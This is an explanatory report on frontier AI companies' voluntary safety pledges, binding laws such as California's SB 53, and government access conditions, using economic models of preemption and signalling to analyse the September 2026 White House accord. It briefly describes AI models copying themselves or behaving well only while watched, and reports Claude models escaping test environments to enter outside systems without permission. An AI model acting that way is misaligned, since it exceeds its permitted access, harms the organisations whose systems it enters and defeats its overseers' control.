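# Voluntary Safety Commitments by Frontier AI Companies and the Conditions Governments Impose

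## Pledges, legal duties and access conditions: the background

Since 2023, frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published promises about how they will test these models, protect them from theft and decide when to release them. No law required the early promises, but California and the European Union have since passed laws that address some of the same issues. In June 2026 the United States government blocked two of Anthropic's models, and lifted the block after the company agreed to report malicious activity and cooperate on release protocols.

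A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, a level that rises as models improve. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many different jobs, such as writing software, summarising a contract and explaining a blood test. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set the frontier just above GPT-4 and Claude 2, then the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The commitments that companies signed around a summit in Seoul ten months later named no models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a public archive's copy of the text, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A narrower category, the covered frontier model, comes from a presidential order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation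 and Security* (2026). The only criterion is skill at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model crosses the classified threshold.

Few firms can pay for the computing power that such models need. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A somewhat wider group has made safety promises. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. A safety framework sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The twelve companies include Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with smaller developers such as Cohere in Canada and Naver in South Korea.

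Most of the promises concern severe harm. One such danger is cyberattack, which prompted the June 2026 order. A model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Another fear is that a model could help a novice with biological weapons as much as an expert adviser would. The version of Anthropic's framework that METR surveyed set a threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use such a weapon. Loss of control is harder to define. It covers a model that acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot easily stop, for instance by copying itself to outside servers or by behaving well only while someone is watching. METR found that biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research were the most common threats across the frameworks, while only some companies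 test for self-copying or deception. Only xAI and Naver list "loss of control" by that name.

Pledges, legal duties and access conditions can overlap. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a class action against OpenAI over a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its AI acted on its own.

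### Three kinds of promise

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. A binding duty is an obligation set by law, with a penalty for breach. An access condition is a term that a company must accept for the government to let it release a model or keep one available.

Pledges, legal duties and access conditions differ in their legal force, regardless of who drafted them. The commitments that the White House said in 2023 it had "secured" from AI companies were voluntary, because a company could decline to sign. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, lets each company decide much of what its framework says, but it still creates a binding duty, because a large developer that departs from its own published framework breaks the law.

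Four questions bring out how the forms differ.

| | Voluntary commitment | Binding duty | Access condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms? | The company, sometimes with a government | A legislature or regulator, which may leave details to the company | The agency that controls access, usually after talks with the company |
| Who can change them? | The company | Whoever can amend or repeal the law | The agency, by a new decision or a new agreement |
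| Who checks? | The company, and any outsiders it lets in | A regulator, prosecutor or court | The agency |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism; the promise itself carries no penalty | A fine or other legal sanction | The agency can withhold or withdraw access |

The table gives typical answers, which some cases fit only loosely. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord that includes rather more checking than the table suggests. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that each company agreed to work with an independent external auditor and to set up a board committee that reads the auditors' reports. Trump also spoke of about ten people who would oversee the whole effort. He described the accord as "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White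 House announced no way to enforce it. In this report's terms, the accord is a voluntary commitment with outside checks.

An agency can also impose an access condition on one company for one model, whereas a statute applies to every company that meets its definition.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

The 2023 commitments began with a meeting in May, when President Biden and Vice President Harris stressed to the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI their responsibility for AI. The companies asked for a further session on cybersecurity. On 21 July, the same four companies, joined by Amazon, Inflection and Meta, announced eight promises at the White House. In that day's fact sheet, preserved as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration also said that an executive order was coming and that it would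 pursue legislation.

Four of the promises deal with safety and security. The companies would have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They would also share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard their unreleased model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy of the model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four concern the public: ways to tell whether AI made a picture or a recording, published reports on what each model can and cannot do, research on harms such as bias, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

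The promises vary a good deal in precision. It is easy to tell whether a company has kept a promise to reward people who report flaws, but a promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks is vague enough to be hard to break. The red-teaming promise is among the more detailed, listing biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the control of physical systems, a model's capacity to "self-replicate", and bias.

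Where the 2023 White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excludes GPT-4. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) therefore reads them as forward-looking, taking effect with the next generation of models. The commitments contain no clauses on inspection or penalties.

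Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September 2023, and the White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action. Some action followed later that year, when Biden's executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, as the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) recounts. Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office.

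The Seoul commitments came out of a series of international AI safety summits that Britain opened at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had signed. The list was far less American than the White House one and included Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR counts four later signatories.

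The White House list consists largely of practices. In Seoul the companies promised something closer to a decision rule, and it runs in steps:

1. The company sets thresholds in advance: levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards.
2. It assesses each frontier model against them, before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds, and how it will put them in place.
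4. If no safeguards can do so, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Each signatory agreed to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each company sets its own thresholds, though the text calls for input from "trusted actors", including home governments where appropriate. Companies may change their approaches if they publish the changes and their reasons. They may also withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. At the end of the summit where the companies made these commitments, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government. These would eventually provide a standard for assessing the companies' own thresholds.

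### One promise in three forms

Take a promise that almost every company has made in some version: "We will test each model before release."

When pre-release testing is a voluntary commitment, its meaning depends on the company. The White House fact sheet of July 2023 said the companies had committed to internal and external testing "of their AI systems before their release", which suggests every system. The longer document limits the commitment to major public releases of models within scope, so it would not cover minor updates or models used only inside the company. The company also chooses the testers and decides how long they get. The 2023 text does not oblige it to hold back a model that does badly, an idea first introduced in the Seoul commitments.

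If a company skips a test it voluntarily agreed to, the likely consequence is embarrassing press coverage. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. For *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly then asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

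If the same sentence were in a statute, the legislature would define what counts as a model, a test and a release, and a company that disliked a definition would have to lobby for an amendment. A regulator could demand the records, and missing a test would be an offence even if the model turned out to be harmless. SB 53 has a similar effect less directly. In the passage that METR quotes, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The company still writes the sentence about testing, but the law holds the company to it. Binding duties can also end, as those in Biden's order did, but only a government can remove them.

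When a safety promise is an access condition, the company negotiates it with a government that controls the release. An agency tells the company that a model will stay unavailable until government testers have examined it, or that it may stay on sale if the next one goes through the government's laboratory first. The company can refuse and forgo the release. If it accepts and later skips a test, the agency can act without first proving a violation in court, as long as it still has legal power over access. In the Anthropic case, that power came from export controls, which the Commerce Department lifted on 30 June 2026, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

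Government testing is not by itself an access condition. The order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, meaning organisations that get a model ahead of the general public. The process resembles the arrangement just described, but the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A company that declines the 30 days can still release its model, so a promise to take part is a voluntary commitment, even though the government designed the process.

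### Announcing a measure before the duty exists

A company pre-announces a safety measure when it publishes the measure before it has any duty to take it. For example, a company that publishes a testing policy in 2023 and becomes subject to a testing law in 2025 has pre-announced the policy. The term refers only to the order of events, not to the company's motive.

Some promises refer to the law that may follow them. The companies at the White House in July 2023 said they intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In the accord of September 2026, the signatories wrote that it may, over time, "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The Seoul text does not refer to any future statute.

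Safety frameworks are the clearest example so far. METR dates the first one to September 2023. Two years later, California required large developers to have one, and several had already posted theirs on their websites. However, a measure announced in advance may not be new. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies already took some of the steps in the September 2026 accord in some form, or had promised them before.

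### Timeline

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make the White House commitments.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen organisations make the Seoul commitments.
- 2 August 2025: The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply, with the European Commission's enforcement powers to follow a year later.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government testing of covered frontier models.
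- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department bars Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported.
- 1 July 2026: Access to the models begins to return, a day after the department lifts the controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.
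- August 2026: The White House completes the voluntary testing framework, which it had still not published on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which runs to fewer than 400 words by the count in AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

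## Announcing measures early to head off or shape regulation

Since the 1990s, economists who study pollution have argued that companies spend money on safety measures before any law requires them partly because a voluntary measure can be cheaper than the law it prevents. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett 1998; final version 2000) opens with the view of Herbert Phillips, technical director of the American association of appliance makers, that the only way to avoid government regulation was "to move faster than the government".

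Heading off regulation means acting voluntarily to make a law less likely or milder. Economists often call this preemption, a word that in US law usually refers to federal law overriding state law. A company may also want a law to pass if it resembles what the company already does, and its announcement can look the same whether it wants to prevent, weaken or encourage a law.

### When a voluntary measure pays

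Suppose that a law would cost a company R, and that it will pass with probability p0 if the company does nothing. A voluntary measure costs c and lowers that probability to p1. The measure pays if

c < (p0 − p1) × R

The right-hand side is the expected cost that the measure removes. If a law would cost the company 100 and has an even chance of passing, the expected cost of doing nothing is 0.5 × 100 = 50. If the company spends 20 on a measure that cuts the chance to 0.2, its expected cost is 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40, which is 10 less. It would gain from any measure with the same effect that cost less than 30. If the measure cost 35, the total would be 55, and the company would do better to do nothing.

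The size of the threat limits what a company will spend. If the law had only one chance in ten of passing, a measure that removed the threat entirely would be worth no more than 10. The cost c should include only what the company would not have spent anyway. A company that already tests its models for its own reasons can announce the testing at almost no extra cost, so even a small fall in the probability of a law would make the announcement worthwhile.

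When several companies face the same law, each has a reason to leave the work of preventing it to the others. Suppose the law would cost each of six companies 100, and a voluntary measure that makes the law less likely costs each company 20. The chance of the law is 0.5 if no company adopts the measure, 0.25 if five do, and 0.2 if all six do. When the other five adopt it, the sixth has an expected cost of 40 if it joins them and 25 if it stays out. Yet all six are better off if they all adopt the measure, at 40 each, than if none does, at 50 each.

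Maxwell and colleagues prove a version of this result. Companies that cannot coordinate still prevent some laws, because each may see that its own contribution could decide whether a law passes. But they do less and succeed in fewer cases than companies that agree on a common level of effort. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint pollution target or face a tax. They found that some companies have an incentive to take part despite the temptation to free-ride.

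### Why the public may settle for less than a law

In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, voluntary pollution cuts make a law less likely because politics is expensive for ordinary people. The companies move first and choose how much to cut. Consumers, who dislike both pollution and high prices, then look at the cuts and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby, and the rules depend on how much each side spends. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

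Campaigning for a law takes effort even before lobbying starts, because people have to learn what the pollution does to them, find others who agree and settle on a demand. If a law would be worth 10 to a consumer who must spend 3 to get it, a voluntary cut in pollution worth slightly more than 7 is enough to stop that consumer from campaigning. The companies can therefore satisfy the public with less than the law would have delivered.

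How much the companies must offer depends on the costs of organising a campaign. If these are very high, no campaign will start and the companies do nothing. As the costs fall, the companies have to offer more. If they fall far enough, satisfying the public can become more expensive than fighting it, and the companies may drop their voluntary measures and risk legislation instead.

Voluntary cuts also change the lobbying if a fight over regulation does break out. Consumers lobby less because they have less left to gain, and companies resist further cuts harder because they have already made the cheaper ones. The resulting law is weaker than it would have been, but under the paper's main assumptions, the voluntary and compulsory cuts together still exceed what the law alone would have achieved.

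The argument assumes that companies cannot reverse the measure. The paper's examples are a cleaner process built into a factory, a legal right sold to an environmental group, and advertising so heavy that the company could never back out. The paper notes that a measure that does not bind the company has no strategic effect. Consumers who expect the company to reverse it once the threat of a law has passed have no reason to refrain from campaigning for one. This condition is hard for AI companies to meet, because most of their pledges are documents that they can rewrite.

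Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, give a regulator the role that consumers have in Maxwell and colleagues' model. Segerson and Wu (2006) describe the regulator as negotiating with one company, or with an industry representative, over how much pollution to cut. A companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), adds the threat that a legislature may act if the two sides don't agree. With one company, there is always an agreement that leaves both sides better off, but how much pollution it cuts depends on the probability of legislation.

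If a law would cost a company 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, the company will accept any agreement that costs it less than 50 and removes the threat of the law. If the chance is only 20%, it will refuse any agreement that costs more than 20. The lower chance also weakens the regulator's position, since the regulator will probably get nothing if it walks away from the talks. Segerson and Miceli conclude that a greater threat generally produces larger cuts in pollution. A large enough threat can, but need not, produce the ideal level of cuts. With several companies, free-riding makes any agreement less likely.

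### When society gains and when it loses

A measure that saves the company money may be good or bad for everyone else. Suppose the law in the worked example has public benefits worth 200 and costs the company 100, so that its net value to society is 100. The voluntary measure lowers the chance of the law by 0.3, an expected loss to society of 30, and costs 20 to carry out. Society therefore gains only if the measure's benefits exceed 50. If they are 60, society is 10 better off. If they are 30, society is 20 worse off, though the company still saves a net 10.

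If the law would instead bring benefits of only 80 against costs of 100, lowering the chance that it passes is worth 6 to society, and the measure needs to bring benefits of only 14 to be worthwhile. Much of the disagreement over voluntary AI commitments comes from different estimates of how good a law would be. People who think a law would prevent disasters should ask for much more than those who expect a clumsy law, who have good reason to accept quite modest pledges in its place.

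Maxwell and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion than this arithmetic suggests. Under their main assumptions, if companies head off a law, both they and consumers end up better off than if there had been no voluntary measure and the two sides had fought over the law. Companies would not pay for the measure unless it raised their profits. Consumers could still fight for the law, and the measure improves the result they would get by doing so, so if they accept the measure instead, they must do at least as well. Both sides also save the cost of lobbying, which the simple arithmetic leaves out.

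That conclusion uses a low benchmark, because the paper also shows that the political fight produces less pollution control than would be best for society. Consumers are numerous, and each leaves the lobbying to others. Voluntary measures can move the result closer to the ideal or further from it. The conclusion also requires consumers to see what they are getting, which is easier with chimney smoke than with the safety of an unreleased AI model. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a 2019 article, adds that the benefits depend on a genuine effort by the companies and may be smaller than those of government regulation.

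Hansen (1997) is more wary of agreements with regulators. In his models, some voluntary agreements raise compliance costs and leave society worse off. An effective veto for the legislature reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

Maxwell and colleagues argue that governments should let companies coordinate on voluntary standards because coordination overcomes free-riding, even though antitrust law usually discourages cooperation between competitors. They also argue that governments should hesitate before paying for consumer groups to take part in regulation. If organising becomes too easy for these groups, companies may give up on voluntary measures, and the public may get a costly fight over regulation instead.

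### What happened to toxic emissions

To test their theory, Maxwell and colleagues looked at seventeen toxic chemicals that American factories released between 1987 and 1992. Total releases fell by 40 percent over those years, although no regulation limited the chemicals. If the threat of regulation caused the decline, releases should have been lower where the threat was greater.

The study measured the threat of regulation by counting each state's members of two large conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, because these members care about pollution and are already organised. But people who care about pollution may also choose to live in clean states, which would produce the same pattern without any threat. To account for this, the study predicted membership from factors such as education and voting, then compared the predicted membership with releases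 per dollar of goods shipped.

States with more members did have lower releases. The average state had a little over two members per thousand residents, and each additional member per thousand was associated with a release rate lower by about 5 percent of the national average. The effect is statistically significant but fairly modest. The general downward trend was larger, at about 9 percent of the average each year, so most of the decline came from something the states had in common.

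A federal disclosure law may be part of that cause. From 1987 companies had to report their releases of several hundred chemicals, and the public first saw the figures in June 1989. The authors think the law made it much easier for campaigners to find out who was polluting, and so increased the threat of further regulation. They cannot test this directly, because nobody collected the data before the law. They point out that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

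In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their releases of seventeen chemicals by 1995, with no penalty for refusing or failing. Releases of those chemicals fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22 percent for the other chemicals that companies had to report. One suggested explanation is that companies took the request as a warning that regulation might follow. The request may also have drawn attention to chemicals that were easier to cut.

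These data support the claim that a threat of regulation leads companies to act. They do not show whether this action then made regulation less likely, and the calculation depends on that fall in probability from p0 to p1.

### Do voluntary programmes reduce demand for laws?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used survey experiments to test how information about companies' voluntary environmental programmes affected demand for government regulation. The participants were voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often press for environmental rules. The experiments covered six environmental issues, and the researchers constructed "deep" and "shallow" versions of the programmes.

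Fairly modest programmes were enough to dissuade all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. This is more surprising for activists and officials, who might have been expected to see through a modest offer. The effect appeared only when nearly all the companies in an industry had joined. In a plain-language account for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra explains that companies may be trying to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that the industry is solving the problem by itself.

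In the inequality, a small c can lower the probability of a law enough to be worthwhile, but one company acting alone probably lowers it very little. Companies therefore have a strong reason to announce their promises jointly and to keep the cost low. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, a later study based on a Swiss survey, describes industry-wide adoption of shallow measures as the most efficient outcome for the companies. No competitor gains an advantage by doing less, and all of them get some protection from political pressure. The arrangement could backfire if critics publicly expose how little the companies are doing.

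Survey answers about the environment are only indirect evidence about AI laws. An official who tells a researcher that a rule seems unnecessary may still vote for it after an accident. But the experiments weaken the objection that a pledge must be costly or legally binding to have political effects. Maxwell and colleagues assumed that the public would not settle for a promise companies could take back, but real people may accept one.

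### Wanting a law that copies the company's own practice

A voluntary measure can also be useful if it leaves the chance of a law unchanged but alters what the law requires. Let R0 be the cost of the law that would pass without the measure, and R1 the cost of the law that would pass with it. The measure then pays if

c < p0 × R0 − p1 × R1

Suppose the law has an even chance of passing whatever the company does, but legislators adopt the company's own milder approach, which costs it 50 instead of the 100 under their original plan. The expected saving is 25, so a measure costing 20 is worthwhile.

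The company may even come to prefer the law to no law. If it already employs outside auditors, a law requiring them might cost it only 5 in paperwork but cost a rival starting from nothing 40. If the rival then raises its prices or delays a product, and the company wins business worth 15 as a result, the company ends up 10 better off. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

Maxwell and colleagues assume that companies are identical and that no new ones can enter, so no company in their model can gain from stricter rules. They cite work by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell in which companies differ. In that work, a company with a high-quality product may act early to influence the minimum standard that a government later sets.

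AI companies try to influence the content of laws. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a document on frontier AI subtitled "A blueprint for a federal framework". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that it came out alongside a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives, and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The timing and the subtitle leave little doubt that OpenAI wanted to shape legislation, but they are not evidence that it wanted to burden its competitors.

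The history of the 2023 White House commitments is also more consistent with shaping regulation than with heading it off. Binding requirements followed within months, in an executive order from President Biden. The order built on commitments that fifteen companies had made by then, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The promises may have made the order milder, but there is no way to know what Biden would have signed without them.

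### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a good case for testing these explanations because the companies made it together, in public, and with a president who opposed new legislation. Its text uses the name Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but President Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI.

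Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. OpenAI's signature came from its president, Greg Brockman. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to put in place:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
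2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve. Maxwell and colleagues recommend this kind of coordination as a remedy for free-riding. But the four layers mostly cover who checks the controls, not how strict the controls must be. Unlike the Seoul commitments, they include no promise to abandon a model that the company cannot make safe.

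The passage on hacking followed disclosures by several AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

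Trump called the unenforced accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse by bad actors. Action against such misuse would not penalise a company for skipping an audit.

#### Did the accord head off a law?

The government treated the accord as an alternative to regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation as Washington's answer to the recent safety failures. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a self-regulation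 standard, though one that leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI.

It is harder to say that the companies signed to prevent a law. A federal statute did not look close in September 2026. Trump opposed one, Congress was at an impasse, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier congressional report. With a low p0, the accord could do little to reduce the expected cost of a law. But the accord probably cost the companies little, since they were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. A low c could make signing worthwhile even if the threat of a law was remote, particularly if the hacking incidents were increasing that threat.

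The government could also act against AI companies without Congress passing a new statute, as it had in June when it blocked two Anthropic models. In July, Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) described export control threats, licensing requirements and negotiations with several agencies, and concluded that AI companies "need to keep the government happy". Signing a document that the president wanted was an easy way to do so. This seems a more plausible motive than fear of a federal statute, but it is an inference from the companies' situation.

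The accord at least roughly satisfies the participation condition that Malhotra and colleagues found. The five best-known American developers signed, as did the leading maker of AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon, which have published their own safety frameworks, did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer. A voter who heard about the ceremony could reasonably have concluded that the industry had joined. The accord does much worse on the condition Maxwell and colleagues set, because nothing stops a company from abandoning the accord. If the accord reduced demand for a law, it did so by raising public confidence or by being useful to politicians who already opposed one.

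#### Did the companies want the accord to become law?

The signatories left room for a later law and wrote that they would take the four steps whether or not anyone required them. A law along those lines would suit them quite well, because it would make audits and board committees compulsory but still let the companies design most of their own controls. Critics of self-regulation want tougher rules. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called for "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the competitive race that leads developers to make unsafe decisions.

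Turning the accord into law might also burden smaller developers more, since a young company may have neither an independent board committee nor money for outside auditors. But the six signatories compete mainly with one another and all accepted the same four layers, so there is little sign so far that they signed to raise rivals' costs.

#### The reasons that the companies gave

The companies themselves explain the accord in terms of safety and trust. They wrote in it that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", and they described the controls and audits as critical to a safe future. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended. Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". Amodei,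 who had argued more prominently than anyone else in the industry for slowing frontier development, spoke of winning the AI race and winning it safely.

These statements are evidence of what the companies wanted people to believe about their motives, and they may well be sincere. A company can fear an accident and want its customers' trust while also hoping to avoid a law. None of the executives quoted above said anything like Phillips's open advice to the appliance industry to act before the government did.

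Asked about the accord after the meeting, Zuckerberg called it "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei also called it "a start". A company that wanted only to prevent legislation would have more reason to present the accord as sufficient, as Sacks did. But the remark committed neither man to anything, and a promise of further voluntary steps can give legislators a reason to wait. The companies' response to an actual bill would be better evidence of their motives. If they opposed a bill that contained only the four layers, that would suggest they had signed the accord to avoid a law. If they supported that bill but resisted anything stricter, that would suggest they wanted to write the law themselves.

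## Pledges as signals to customers, staff, investors and rivals

A safety pledge can benefit an AI company even when no law is coming, because outsiders cannot easily see how careful the company is. Customers, recruits and investors might treat a careful company better if they could recognise one, so a careless company also has a reason to call itself careful.

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it takes almost no money or effort to make, nobody can verify it and lying carries no penalty. Cheap talk can still be informative if both sides want the same thing, as when two friends tell each other where they will meet. It is much less useful when the speaker gains from misleading the listener. A costly signal is an action that is easier for an honest sender to take than for a dishonest one, so an audience can learn something from seeing who takes it.

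### When a pledge separates the careful from the careless

Suppose a company gains 25 units of profit if its audience believes it is careful, and it can pledge to let outsiders test its models. Testing costs a careful company 10 units, because it already does most of the work. It costs a careless company 40, because the testers find faults that it must fix before it can release its product. The careful company gains 15 by pledging, while the careless one would lose 15 and so doesn't pledge. Anyone who sees a pledge can therefore conclude that the company is careful.

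Now suppose that nobody checks the pledges. Writing and publicising a pledge costs either company 2, and each would gain 23 if the audience believed it, so both pledge. The audience sees the same promise from both companies, so the pledge doesn't help it tell them apart. Companies may keep pledging anyway, because once every competitor has a pledge, a company without one looks suspicious.

A pledge separates the two kinds of company only if

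cost to a careful company < gain from belief < cost to a careless company

A pledge can be expensive and still fail to distinguish the two companies. If testing cost each of them 10, both would pay for it. Both would also pay if being believed were worth 50, because the careless company could spend its 40 and still come out 10 ahead. In that case the pledge would not show which company was careless, but the public would be safer if the 40 were spent on fixing faults.

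Checks can deter false pledges without catching every company that breaks one. Suppose a pledge costs a careless company 2 and brings it 25, and the company loses 60 if someone exposes it for breaking the pledge. It will pledge unless the chance of exposure is above 23/60, or about 38 percent. If it would lose only 20, it will pledge even when exposure is certain.

### Business customers

Business customers can ask for documents before they sign a contract. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, where the company describes how it meets its voluntary commitments, mentions a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The company also shares the results of independent cybersecurity assessments. The certificate and assessments work somewhat like the outside testing in the example, since a company without proper procedures would have to create some to pass. But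 the certificate covers how a company manages AI, and a well-managed company can still release a dangerous model.

The same page names Britain's AI Security Institute among the outside bodies that have tested Anthropic's models. A company can truthfully list its testers without saying which models they tested, so a customer could assume that the institute sees every model before release. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a *Financial Times* report that the institute had no pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

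It is also unclear how much customers will pay for protection against catastrophes. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to unpopular Claude releases, an impressive rival model from OpenAI and problems over how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model. These are mostly complaints about quality and confidentiality. One commentator's reading of one quarter is weak evidence, but a company that buys help with programming probably cares first about whether the code works and who can read it. If customers' belief in a company's care is worth only 8, even a careful company will not spend 10 on testing to earn it.

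### Staff and recruits

Employees are harder to fool because many of them can see whether the company does what it promised. Anthropic's staff can report violations of its safety framework through an anonymous channel, and the company has two other channels for safety concerns. A careful company loses little by setting up an anonymous channel, but a careless one would receive many embarrassing reports, and staff whose reports led to no action might take them to the press. Employees therefore make broken promises more likely to be exposed, which customers can do little to bring about.

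Many employees of AI companies care about safety. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the frontier companies of "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026).

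Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend), replied while working there that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI. Outsiders learn more from such an admission than from a published promise because the admission is awkward for the company.

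Coxon's departure also complicates the idea that pledges keep staff loyal. A company that recruits people by promising to be careful hires employees who notice when it isn't, and who may object to conduct that another company's staff would accept. This makes a broken promise more damaging to the company. But employees who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet, especially before a stock market listing. Petitions and resignations are weaker evidence about recruits, who also compare pay, colleagues and access to computing power.

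### Investors and Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, as a step towards selling shares to the public. A prospectus has different legal consequences from a blog post, because US securities law lets investors sue over a false statement or omission in it that matters to the value of the shares. Before the filing, The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because discussing it set the company's products apart from its competitors'.

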